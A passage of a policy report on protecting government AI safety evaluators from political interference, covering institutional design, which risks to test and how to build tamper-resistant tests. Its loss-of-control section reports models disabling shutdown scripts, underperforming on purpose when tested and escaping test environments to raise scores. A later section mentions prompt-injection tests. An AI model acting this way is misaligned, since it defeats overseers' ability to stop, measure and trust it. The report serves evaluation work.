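None of this is law yet. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Two days earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

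Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, have a similar bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would also establish the centre within NIST (*Tech bills of the week*). Some members of Congress have considered moving the centre to the Energy, War or State departments, according to Transformer, because the Commerce Department's job is to promote economic growth. A move to the Energy Department might improve the tests, because it has more expertise on weapons. But the energy secretary also serves at the president's pleasure, so a move alone would not make the centre more independent.

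### UK AISI without a statute

No law establishes UK AISI either. Ministers created it, narrowed its remit and moved it between departments by administrative decision, and they could close it the same way. The prime minister may have good reasons to keep it close, since its advice reaches decision-makers more easily than the US centre's does. But its freedom to publish depends on custom and ministers' goodwill.

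The Labour government once planned to make the institute an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but don't run from day to day. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised legislation to do this in November 2024, but Parliament hasn't passed such a law.

Britain would find it legally easier than the United States to give evaluators this protection. Parliament can restrict ministers' power to dismiss an official because it faces no rule like the one in *Slaughter*, and it has done so for the chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility. A simple majority could repeal the restriction, but the government would have to propose and defend the repeal openly. A short act could leave UK AISI in the Cabinet Office and still give its director control over methods and a duty to publish, much like the arrangement for Britain's air accident investigators inside the transport ministry.

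The table compares the two AI evaluators with some of the older bodies.

| Body | Who appoints its head or members | Who can dismiss them | Must it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | The president, with the Senate's consent | The president, for any reason | Yes, on dates announced in advance |
| Congressional Budget Office | The leaders of the two chambers | Either chamber, by a vote | Yes, for most bills that committees approve |
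| Office for Budget Responsibility | The chancellor, with a parliamentary committee's consent | The chancellor, with the same committee's consent | Yes, at least twice a year |
| NTSB | The president, with the Senate's consent | The president, by law only for cause, though *Slaughter* puts that limit in doubt | Yes |
| US centre under H.R. 9363 | The commerce secretary | The commerce secretary, with no stated limits | No |
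| UK AISI | The government, under civil service rules | The government, under civil service rules | No |

All four older bodies have a duty to publish, including the two whose leaders a president has dismissed. So this duty is probably more valuable to an AI evaluator than protecting its director from dismissal, and in the United States it is also easier to defend in court.

### Outside assessors

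The Federation of American Scientists proposes bringing in federally funded research centres to check the classified cyber tests that the National Security Agency (NSA) now controls. Its candidates include a MITRE centre, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they don't take money from the companies whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

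This proposal is the easiest to carry out, because it requires no new institution and lets outsiders examine secret tests without publishing them. Its weakness is that the NSA sponsors the computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so that centre would be checking the work of its main customer. A centre with a different sponsor, such as one of the Energy Department's laboratories, would be better. The assessors would also need a way to report disagreements to Congress, because otherwise the agency could ignore their objections in private.

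### A clearinghouse for auditors

The Federation of American Scientists has also proposed a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to AI companies. Companies that opted in would fund it through fees. Because the clearinghouse would choose the auditor, a company couldn't pick a lenient one.

Pollution auditing provides good evidence that auditors report more honestly when they are independent of the companies they audit. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. AI audits are harder to recheck than chimney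 readings, but the incentives are similar.

However, the experiment dealt with pressure from companies, not governments. The federation presents its plan partly as a response to *Slaughter*, but the clearinghouse would be a federal body with power over private auditors. A president could probably fire its head and appoint a replacement who would accredit friendly firms or assign them the most sensitive audits. Random assignment would make it much harder to steer audits to those firms, while public accreditation rules and a right of appeal to a court would help prevent biased accreditation.

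The fees would protect the clearinghouse from budget cuts, but because the scheme is voluntary, a company that expected a bad result could stay out. Private auditors would also need access to secret information to test for nuclear risks, so the clearinghouse could supplement government testing but not replace it.

### Licensed private verifiers

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would make outside checks compulsory. An earlier draft of their legislation, the Great American AI Act, would have had the US centre certify "independent verification organizations" to audit large developers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The verifiers would check whether developers followed transparency rules, a narrower job than testing whether a model can help build a weapon.

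The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would put a new under secretary of commerce in charge of licensing. It has gone to two House committees (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*). Developers would also have to publish reports on their models' risks and tell the under secretary about serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

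The commerce secretary would appoint this under secretary without Senate confirmation. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Senate confirms all the department's other under secretaries, and suggests that the difference is left over from the earlier draft, in which the secretary appointed the centre's director. Even if unintended, the difference would let an official whom no one outside the administration had approved control every verifier's licence. A verifier that criticised a favoured company might worry about having its licence renewed. If developers also choose and pay their verifiers, as the earlier draft appears to allow, verifiers would have reason to please both the developers and the official.

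The bill contains one strong protection against a partisan federal government. State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports, and those who did could themselves sue for the fines. If a Republican administration ignored a serious incident, a Democratic attorney general in California could act on it, and a Republican in Texas could do the same under a Democratic president. Dividing enforcement between officials who answer to different voters is one of the few protections here that doesn't depend on the president's restraint, though companies may fear politically motivated lawsuits, with some reason.

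### Who chooses the questions and who reports the answers

The most serious objection to this protection is that it could free experts from democratic control. Roberts argues in *Slaughter* that when officials use power badly, voters need to know whom to blame. He adds that agencies outside the president's control often become more obedient to Congress instead. In his concurrence, Justice Neil Gorsuch doubts that neutral experts exist, because policy "almost always requires tradeoffs between competing values".

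Gorsuch is right that elected politicians should decide policy, including how much risk the public should accept and what to do about a dangerous model. But whether a model completed one simulated attack in ten is a factual question, and voters gain nothing when a minister can alter the answer. Politicians should choose the questions and decide what to do about the results, while experts choose the methods and report what they find. The Office for Budget Responsibility already works roughly like this. Ministers set taxes and spending, and the office estimates the effects of only their policies.

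Publication also strengthens the kind of accountability Roberts describes. If a president allows a model's release despite a warning, voters can judge that decision only if they know about the warning. If evaluators report privately, the president can later blame them for missing the danger, and they can't easily reply.

The division isn't perfectly clean, because politicians can get the answer they want by choosing the question, as Senate Republicans did with their baseline. Experts can also let their own values shape the methods, for example by setting a low computing budget. They can address this by publishing their methods before they test.

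In Britain, when a department's top official thinks a minister's spending plan is improper or poor value for money, the official can ask for a written direction to proceed. The minister can still insist, but the department normally publishes the direction. A government could apply the same rule to its AI evaluator. Ministers could order the evaluator to drop or add a subject only through a signed, published instruction, and the evaluator could publish its objections. A president could still stop tests for loss of control, but voters would know who had made the decision.

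## Deciding which risks belong in a permanent core

A published instruction would show voters which minister had dropped a subject, but it wouldn't prevent the change. For a few subjects, a legislature could require testing regardless of who governs. It would have to choose them carefully, because a new government is more likely to attack the whole list if some entries seem to reflect its opponents' politics.

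### What the official lists have in common

Several governments have already listed serious AI risks, and their lists are a good source of candidates for the core. The House Science Committee's version of H.R. 9363 names cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and lets the director add other subjects. UK AISI works on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, as well as fraud, child sexual abuse and AI's influence on people's views.

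Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, the code requires companies to assess four risks every time: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives major accidents and harm to democratic processes as examples.

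California's SB 53, a state law from September 2025, is the only one of these to define catastrophe with numbers. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

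- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The figure of 50 is a political choice. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill set it at more than 100 people. China's accident rules set the threshold for the most serious category at 30 deaths, 100 serious injuries or 100 million yuan (about $14 million) in direct losses. These differences matter less to an evaluator than to a lawyer, because a test can show whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen would work, but not whether the pathogen would kill 40 people or 400.

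China's list is the longest. Version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework covered weapons, loss of control and information content, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls an "unwavering focus" of the Communist Party. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also lists discrimination by algorithms and has a section on cyberattack. Its supply-chain risks include countries using export controls to cut off chips and software. American officials regard those controls as a security measure, so an official list of safety risks can include one side of a political dispute. The framework isn't binding, but the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it to assess companies.

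| Subject | H.R. 9363 | UK AISI | EU code | SB 53 | China's Framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, always | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes, always | Yes, if the model acts without oversight | Yes |
| Loss of control | Not named | Yes | Yes, always | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation or misinformation | No | Only as research on persuasion | Yes, always, as harmful manipulation | No | Yes, as information content |
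| Discrimination | No | No | Only under fundamental rights | No | Yes |

Weapons and cyberattack are on every list, and only the American federal bill omits loss of control. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* draws a similar conclusion from a wider group that includes the United Arab Emirates. It finds "a shared instinct" that someone should test for four specific dangers before a company releases a model.

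The table overstates this agreement. SB 53's wording on cyberattack seems to exclude help that a model gives a hacker who supervises it at every step, which is the kind of help many cyber tests try to measure. Governments can also name a risk without testing for it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that Chinese labs acknowledge tests for dangerous capabilities but haven't adopted them systematically.

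### Three sorting questions

Official lists show what governments agree on now, but they don't explain why the agreement should last. Three questions help to identify subjects that could survive a change of government:

- Is the harm physical or financial, and could people count it afterwards?
- Would the major parties and rival governments all call it a harm?
- Can a grader score the test without deciding who is right in a political dispute?

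Counting harms matters because it lets outsiders check the evaluator. If an evaluator rates a model harmless and criminals then use it to shut down hospitals, the closed wards and repair bills are evidence against the rating.

Most large governments carry out cyberattacks themselves, and SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. The question about agreement should therefore be whether each government would call something a harm if it happened to its own people. Chemical weapons and cyberattacks on hospitals clearly pass this test. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) describes an April meeting in London at which Chinese and Western researchers also called AI cyberattacks and biological misuse shared threats. They warned that groups with limited skills might acquire some state-level cyberattack methods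 within a year.

A subject belongs in the core if the answer to all three questions is yes. Six other subjects are harder to place.

| Subject | Countable harm? | Agreed to be a harm? | Can graders avoid taking sides? | Best place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human control | Yes, if it happened | Yes, but not how likely it is | Yes | Core |
| Political persuasion | No | No, it depends on the use | Yes | Own module |
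| Election misinformation | Rarely | Yes in principle | Only on plain facts | Own module |
| Foreign propaganda | No | Each side objects to the other's | Only when counting refusals | Own module |
| Child sexual abuse material | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Own module, permanently |
| Discrimination | Often | Yes, but not how to define it | In some tests | Own module |

### Loss of human control

No catastrophe has yet occurred because people lost control of an AI system, so evaluators test for warning signs. TC260's new framework describes several that the industry has reported. Some models changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working after a user told them to stop. Others performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

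A grader can check whether the shutdown script still works and whether the model left its test environment. It is harder to tell whether a model that ignored a shutdown command was resisting control or just prioritizing its task. Disagreement over that question is technical rather than partisan.

Rival governments also describe loss of control as a harm. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping calling for measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American research institute that wants international limits on AI, chose the quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they may overstate that willingness. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a separate heading for assessing this risk.

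Experts disagree more about how urgent the problem is. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it considered loss of control unlikely in the near term. Brookings was similarly dismissive in 2025. This disagreement is a reason to test, since better evidence about what models do could help settle how likely the danger is.

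Loss of control therefore belongs in the core, and its absence from H.R. 9363 is the bill's main gap in coverage. The bill's general wording lets each director decide whether to include it. Congress could prevent this by naming the behaviours to test for, such as resisting shutdown, self-copying and deceiving evaluators. A list of behaviours would leave directors less room for interpretation than a phrase like "demonstrable risks".

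### Measuring political persuasion

Political persuasion sounds impossible to test without taking sides, but researchers from UK AISI and several universities have done so on a large scale. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model, and rated it again. The researchers told the model which position to argue for and compared the results with a control group that had no persuasive conversation:

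effect = average final agreement after persuasion − average final agreement in the control group

If the control group ends at 45 and the other group at 55, the effect is ten points. The calculation is the same whether the model argued for higher taxes or lower ones, so the evaluator doesn't need to know which tax policy is better.

A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and xAI's Grok 3 by 9.1. Across the experiments, models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models given a basic instruction to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. A month after one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

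A second set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled people across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Their advantage seems to come mainly from how much information they can supply. When the researchers limited an AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

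Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. These people had also volunteered for paid conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes, and most voters probably wouldn't discuss policy with a chatbot for that long.

The experiments show that an evaluator can measure persuasive power without judging which opinion is correct, but choosing the issues still requires some political judgement. For much of the 2025 study, GPT-4o wrote two liberal and two conservative positions on each topic, which the researchers reviewed. A party could dispute that balance. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over people ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across ten issues, so choosing different issues could change the size of the result, though probably not its direction.

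Checking whether a model's claims are true is more contentious. In the 2025 study, 62% of the claims by the March version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Another language model judged the claims, and its judgements agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, but this won't reassure a politician who distrusts fact-checkers. An evaluator should therefore report persuasive power and accuracy separately, so that a dispute about one doesn't discredit the other.

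Persuasion stays out of the core because people disagree about whether it is a harm. In the 2026 experiments, participants also gave more to Save the Children when Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded them than when professional fundraisers did. Charity fundraising and a foreign government's secret campaign could get the same test score. The EU code covers only "harmful" manipulation, so someone still has to decide which persuasion counts as harmful. A separate module could report the size of the effect and leave that decision to politicians.

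### Election misinformation and foreign propaganda

Some false claims about elections are easy to identify. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) describes a fake video in which the candidate Catherine Connolly appeared to have withdrawn from Ireland's 2025 presidential election. Any party would object to such a video about its own candidate. An evaluator could ask a model to make one about candidates from each party and count the refusals, without judging anyone's policies.

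The harm is much harder to measure. Connolly won the election, and nobody knows how many votes she lost because of the video. Most disputed election claims are also less clear-cut. A statement that an opponent's budget would ruin the health service mixes fact, forecast and opinion, and the two parties would grade it differently. A module on elections could stay neutral by testing only plain facts, such as polling dates and who is standing, but it would then miss much of what people mean by misinformation.

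Foreign propaganda is even less suitable for the core. Washington and Beijing both object to hostile propaganda but disagree about what counts as such, whereas both can recognise a power station disabled by a cyberattack. Scores for Chinese Communist Party narratives therefore need a separate report from chemical weapons results, or Chinese readers will have a reason to dismiss both. Separating them should be easy, because NIST already lists foreign political bias under a different heading from the US centre's cyber, chemistry and biology evaluations.

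### Child sexual abuse material and discrimination

Child sexual abuse material is illegal in the United States, Britain and China, and no major party in those countries wants to legalize it. Investigators can count images and often identify victims, although a wholly synthetic image may not show a real child. Graders can use the legal definitions that courts already have. A test for this material could therefore survive a change of government as easily as a test for weapons.

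AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery doesn't fit well in a catastrophic-risk programme, because the harm accumulates over many separate crimes and the tests need different specialists. Evaluators may also break the law by creating illegal images when they check whether a model will produce them. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers do this work lawfully. A permanent module under a child-protection body would be better than adding the subject to the duties of biologists and cyber experts.

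Discrimination comes closer to passing all three questions than supporters of a narrow core might expect. A lost job or a refused loan is a financial harm, and both American parties say they oppose racial discrimination. If a hiring model recommends 300 interviews from 1,000 CVs, but only 240 after an evaluator changes the names, a grader can measure the gap just by counting, and both parties would probably object to it.

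Democrats and Republicans would disagree more when the applicants differ, because one rule for everyone can then select two groups at different rates. Many Democrats would treat a large gap in these rates as possible evidence of discrimination, but in April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give such cases lower priority. A test that uses identical CVs might therefore keep bipartisan support even if a broader discrimination programme didn't.

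The three questions alone can't justify leaving that test out of the core. The better reason is that discrimination usually builds up over many decisions, and regulators and courts can discover and correct at least some of it after a model's release, whereas they can't recall a pathogen. SB 53 makes a similar distinction by requiring a single incident. But giving priority to sudden, irreversible harm is a value judgement, and people rejected by a hiring model may not share it.

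### Is a narrow core itself a political choice?

Critics can argue that such a core protects people from disasters that may never happen while neglecting people AI already harms. The World Internet Conference report partly supports them, finding that crime, false information and failures in critical systems have already caused considerable harm, while the conditions that might trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. The law firm Goodwin notes in *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) that SB 53 concentrates on catastrophe "rather than more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns".

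Requiring agreement also lets any party keep a subject out of the core by disputing that it is a harm, however strong the evidence. Counting harms favours some victims over others, because a billion dollars of property damage is easier to add up than a billion small invasions of privacy.

The critics are right that a narrow core is a political choice. Its advantage is that both parties can accept it. Harms outside the core can have their own modules, each with its own responsible body. In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission already enforces the law on discrimination at work, and Britain has the Equality and Human Rights Commission. Their staff know far more about discrimination than chemical weapons experts do. If a new government closed the discrimination module, tests for weapons risks could continue.

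That arrangement protects the weapons tests better than it protects people from discrimination. Trump removed two Democratic members of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in January 2025, so giving a module to an established body doesn't shield it from political interference. Legislators who favour a narrow core should create and fund the discrimination module in the same law as the core, because a promise to deal with it later would be easy to break.

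The veto is easier to limit. Legislators could require broad agreement to add a subject to the core but keep it there until a new law removes it. A party that later decided cyber tests were partisan would have to pass a law to end them.

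## Designing tests whose results do not depend on who governs

A law can require every administration to test AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, but it can't guarantee that the tests will always measure the same thing. Officials who couldn't drop the subject could still hide its results in an overall score, rewrite the questions or withhold the report. Nine design rules would make these tactics harder to carry out or easier to notice. Government evaluators already follow most of the rules in some of their work, though none seems to follow all nine.

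### Separate modules with no combined score

A module has its own questions, scoring and report, so an evaluator can add or drop it without changing the others. The modules' scores should stay separate too. Suppose an agency scores two models from 0 to 1 on catastrophic safety, meaning how reliably they avoid helping with mass harm, and on meeting the government's content standard, then combines each model's two scores.

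| | Catastrophic safety | Content | Combined, with 50% weight on catastrophic safety | Combined, with 80% weight on catastrophic safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

If w is the weight on catastrophic safety, the combined scores are

A = 0.9w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 + 0.4w

B = 0.7w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.2w

The two are equal when 0.6w = 0.4, so when w is two thirds. Model B ranks first below that weight and model A above it. A new government could reverse the ranking by raising the weight from 60% to 70%, without retesting either model or changing any of the four separate scores. It could give respectable reasons for either weight.

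Combined scores can mislead even without political pressure. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by the Singaporean and Korean AI safety institutes. The institutes gave three models 12 routine office tasks and scored whether each model did the job correctly and whether it protected confidential data. In Singapore's runs of one customer service task, two of the models always did the job correctly but always broke at least one data rule, so averaging the two scores would have made them look mediocre at both.

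A weak model can also look safe because it fails before it reaches anything dangerous. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models resisted malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages better in tests in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute suspected that the models followed Farsi instructions less well, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

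Government testers broadly accept this rule. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists separate reporting of each evaluation among the points on which ten institutes agree. But readers will still want a single ranking, and a department buying a model has to weigh its strengths and weaknesses. Such weighting does little harm if the buyer chooses and publishes the weights. Weights can also be used within a module, as in the US centre's capability index, which gives five fields equal weight.

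A more serious drawback of separate modules is that an agency can easily drop one. If it publishes five reports one year and four the next, few people may notice, whereas a missing part would visibly break a combined index. The agency could guard against this by listing every module in the programme in each report, with "not tested" and a reason beside any it left out.

### Questions, scoring and thresholds fixed before testing

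An evaluator that settles its methods in advance can't choose the ones that give a convenient answer. Scientists call this preregistration. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, describes it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments before setting up the model. Evaluators should also draft the results report beforehand. If the draft already includes the sentence "the model completed __ of ten attempts", its writers will find it harder to switch to a more flattering measure later.

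Evaluators can't fix every part of a test in advance, because they have to adjust prompts and settings to get a model's best performance. The guide therefore splits the questions into three sets. Testers experiment freely on two to five questions, tune the set-up on roughly 70% to 80% of the total, and report the result on the remaining 20% to 30%, which they shouldn't look at while tuning.

Splitting a test's questions between tuning and reporting makes the reported score somewhat less precise. A score of 67% on all 600 questions of DualChem, Scale AI's chemistry test, has a margin of error of just under four points either way. If testers used 450 questions for tuning and reported results on the other 150, the margin would be about 7.5 points.

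Fixed plans can also contain mistakes. In the cyber tests that Seah and colleagues report, the instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", and this error alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. An evaluator should be free to correct such errors, even in a fixed plan, if it publishes the scores from before and after the correction.

Outsiders also need a way to know that the evaluator wrote its plan before testing. The US centre said it had committed to its benchmarks before testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, but readers had to take its word. An evaluator could file its plan with an auditor or another government's institute. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the plan, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The fingerprint would let it keep the questions secret and prove later that it hadn't changed them.

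A government could still preregister a biased plan, such as an easy test with a high threshold. Preregistration makes that choice public before anyone knows which company it will help, so it works better against favouritism towards a company than against a general wish for reassuring results.

### Checking whether graders of opposed parties agree

Written scoring rules still leave graders some discretion, and an evaluator can measure how much this matters. It can give the same answers to graders with opposed political views and compare their marks. Simple agreement is a poor measure, because two people who marked at random would agree on some answers. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic in psychology and medicine, corrects for this:

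κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose, in a second invented example, that a Republican and a Democrat grade answers from a chemistry module. Each decides that 60% of the answers would help someone make a weapon. By chance, both would say yes to 36% of the answers (0.6 × 0.6) and no to 16% (0.4 × 0.4), so they would agree on 52%. They actually agree on 94%:

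κ = (0.94 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.875

They then grade answers about politics, and each marks half of them as biased. Chance agreement is 50%, and they actually agree on 70%:

κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4

This gap would show that the political results depend heavily on which of the two does the grading, while the chemistry results barely do. The headline figures would not reveal this, because both graders would report that 50% of the political answers were biased even though they disagreed on 30 of every 100. Each might be flagging mainly the answers that favour the other side.

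The gap wouldn't prove that politics was the cause, because the rule on bias might be vague. To find out, the evaluator should also compare graders from the same party. If two Republicans also reach a kappa of only 0.4, the rule needs rewriting. If they reach 0.85 with each other and 0.4 with Democrats, the disagreement is probably political. Even a high kappa doesn't mean the graders are right, since both could make the same mistake.

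The network's guide recommends measuring agreement between graders, but its members' joint exercises have compared people with language models, not Republicans with Democrats. In the Singaporean and Korean test, the grading model agreed with human reviewers on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. Most criteria were met, however, so the graders would often have agreed by chance. If each grader passed 90% of the criteria, for instance, chance agreement would be 82%. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, would then be about 0.96 and 0.76, so the gap between the two sets of runs may matter more than the raw percentages suggest.

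Seah and colleagues found much more disagreement. Two grading models differed from people on whether an AI agent had behaved safely in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and the language, and were usually more lenient. In one task, an agent was told to move money from stolen accounts, and the grading models classed the task as harmless. People also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

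More concrete rules probably contributed to the clearer results in the Singaporean and Korean test, although the models and tasks also differed. For example, graders checked whether an email contained any API keys (passwords for software) instead of whether it contained "sensitive information". A rule like that leaves little for a grader's politics to influence. But relying too much on such rules would push evaluators towards whatever is easy to check and away from more important questions that are harder to reduce to yes or no, such as whether a set of chemical instructions would work in a novice's kitchen.

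### Estimates reported apart from verdicts

The evaluator should publish what it measured and how certain it is, and a minister or senior official should publish the decision separately, under their own name. A new government can then change the decision without changing the evaluator's findings.

Evaluators need to report a range with each estimate. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute published by the country's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87% may be no better. A minister who wanted to favour the rival could still choose it, but couldn't honestly say that the test had shown it was better.

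Scale and the US centre divide the work on DualChem in a similar way. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and "ultimately make the policy decisions". This may give the government too large a role, because a score of 67% on chemistry questions isn't an estimate of danger. Chemists need to work out how much a model with that score would help a novice. If political staff did this instead, their estimate could be slanted even if the scores were neutral.

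Ministers may find a bare estimate unhelpful and ignore it, as officials apparently did with the US centre's results in June 2026. The institutes agree that headline findings should make sense to non-specialists. That is good advice, but simple words can reintroduce a verdict. An evaluator can truthfully describe the same model's skills as "significantly below" those of its rivals, which sounds reassuring, or as "enough to break into a small company", which sounds alarming. Evaluators could limit the problem by deciding in advance which words go with which scores.

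### Numbered versions, with old questions rerun

Tests have to change because old questions become too easy for new models and attackers find new methods. A government could use these legitimate updates to make the results look better or worse. The network's guide recommends numbering each version as programmers number software, for example 1.0.0. The first number changes when the design changes significantly, the second when testers add or adjust something, and the third when they fix a bug.

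A version number shows that the test has changed but not how much the change affected scores. To measure that, the evaluator has to run old models on the new test or new models on the old questions. Suppose a model scores 40% on version 1, and its successor scores 55% on version 2 a year later. If the older model scores 50% on version 2, ten points of the 15-point gain come from the easier test and five from the newer model. The US centre did this in December 2025, when it enlarged its set of questions about Chinese Communist Party narratives and ran older models on the new set.

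Rerunning a test is hard because developers withdraw old models, and hosting companies can change how a model runs without changing its name, for example by compressing it to save money. The guide therefore tells evaluators to record the exact model version, the host, the settings and the version of the test code, and to keep full logs of the questions and answers. A later government's experts could also use those logs to regrade old answers under new rules, which is cheaper than rerunning a test and works even if the model no longer exists.

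Old questions also become less useful. Once every leading model scores nearly 100%, evaluators can't use the questions to tell the models apart. The longer a question stays in use, the more likely it is to leak. An evaluator could keep a small, secret set of old questions only for comparison and retire a few each year.

### Secret questions held by more than one body

Secrecy keeps test questions out of training data, but if only one agency holds the questions, nobody else can tell whether it has replaced the hard ones. A second organization with an identical copy can rerun the test or confirm that the questions haven't changed.

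NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched on 27 July 2026, goes some way towards making test results independent of who governs. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), outside organisations submit original data and a task, and developers submit models. NIST runs the models on the data in an isolated system, so developers never see the test material. It plans to publish a leaderboard with a measure of uncertainty for each score. Participation is voluntary, according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026).

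The organisation that supplies the data presumably keeps a copy, so if NIST reported an odd result, the supplier could in principle run the same test, at least on any model that the public can use. NIST also says it will test models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, which makes it harder to favour one company by testing a rival late.

The platform doesn't yet test for catastrophic risks. Its first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, and it launched with results from one model. NIST hopes to expand to hundreds of tests, some using sensitive government data, but its plans cover only unclassified material, which would rule out most questions about nuclear weapons. NIST will also choose the early data suppliers, based on how useful their tests would be and how easy they would be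 to add, so it still decides which subjects are tested.

DualChem is closer to a catastrophic-risk test held by two organizations. Scale and the US centre announced their partnership in February 2025 and released the test 20 months later. By then the centre had changed its name twice and lost two directors. The work evidently survived, perhaps partly because a signed research agreement committed both sides to it. Fenkell also said Scale could build similar tests on any subject the government cares about.

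An outside partner has interests too. Scale sells testing, and Meta, which develops its own models, took a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. The stake is not evidence of bias in DualChem, but readers should know about it because Scale has ranked about 30 leading models. The Canadian post includes conflicts of interest among the minimum disclosures every evaluator should make.

Each extra holder of the test questions makes a leak more likely. The Canadian post argues that evaluators have to withhold a large share of their questions, because developers can use published ones to generate similar training material. It suggests that the government institutes are well placed to hold the secret questions. For weapons questions, two holders are probably enough if they don't answer to the same minister.

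### The same tests for domestic and foreign models

An evaluator that gives every model the same test can't reserve harder questions for foreign models. The US centre, CAISI, already compares Chinese and American models on shared benchmarks, as it did with UK AISI for Kimi K3. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI also controlled the computing budget and software tools it gave each model.

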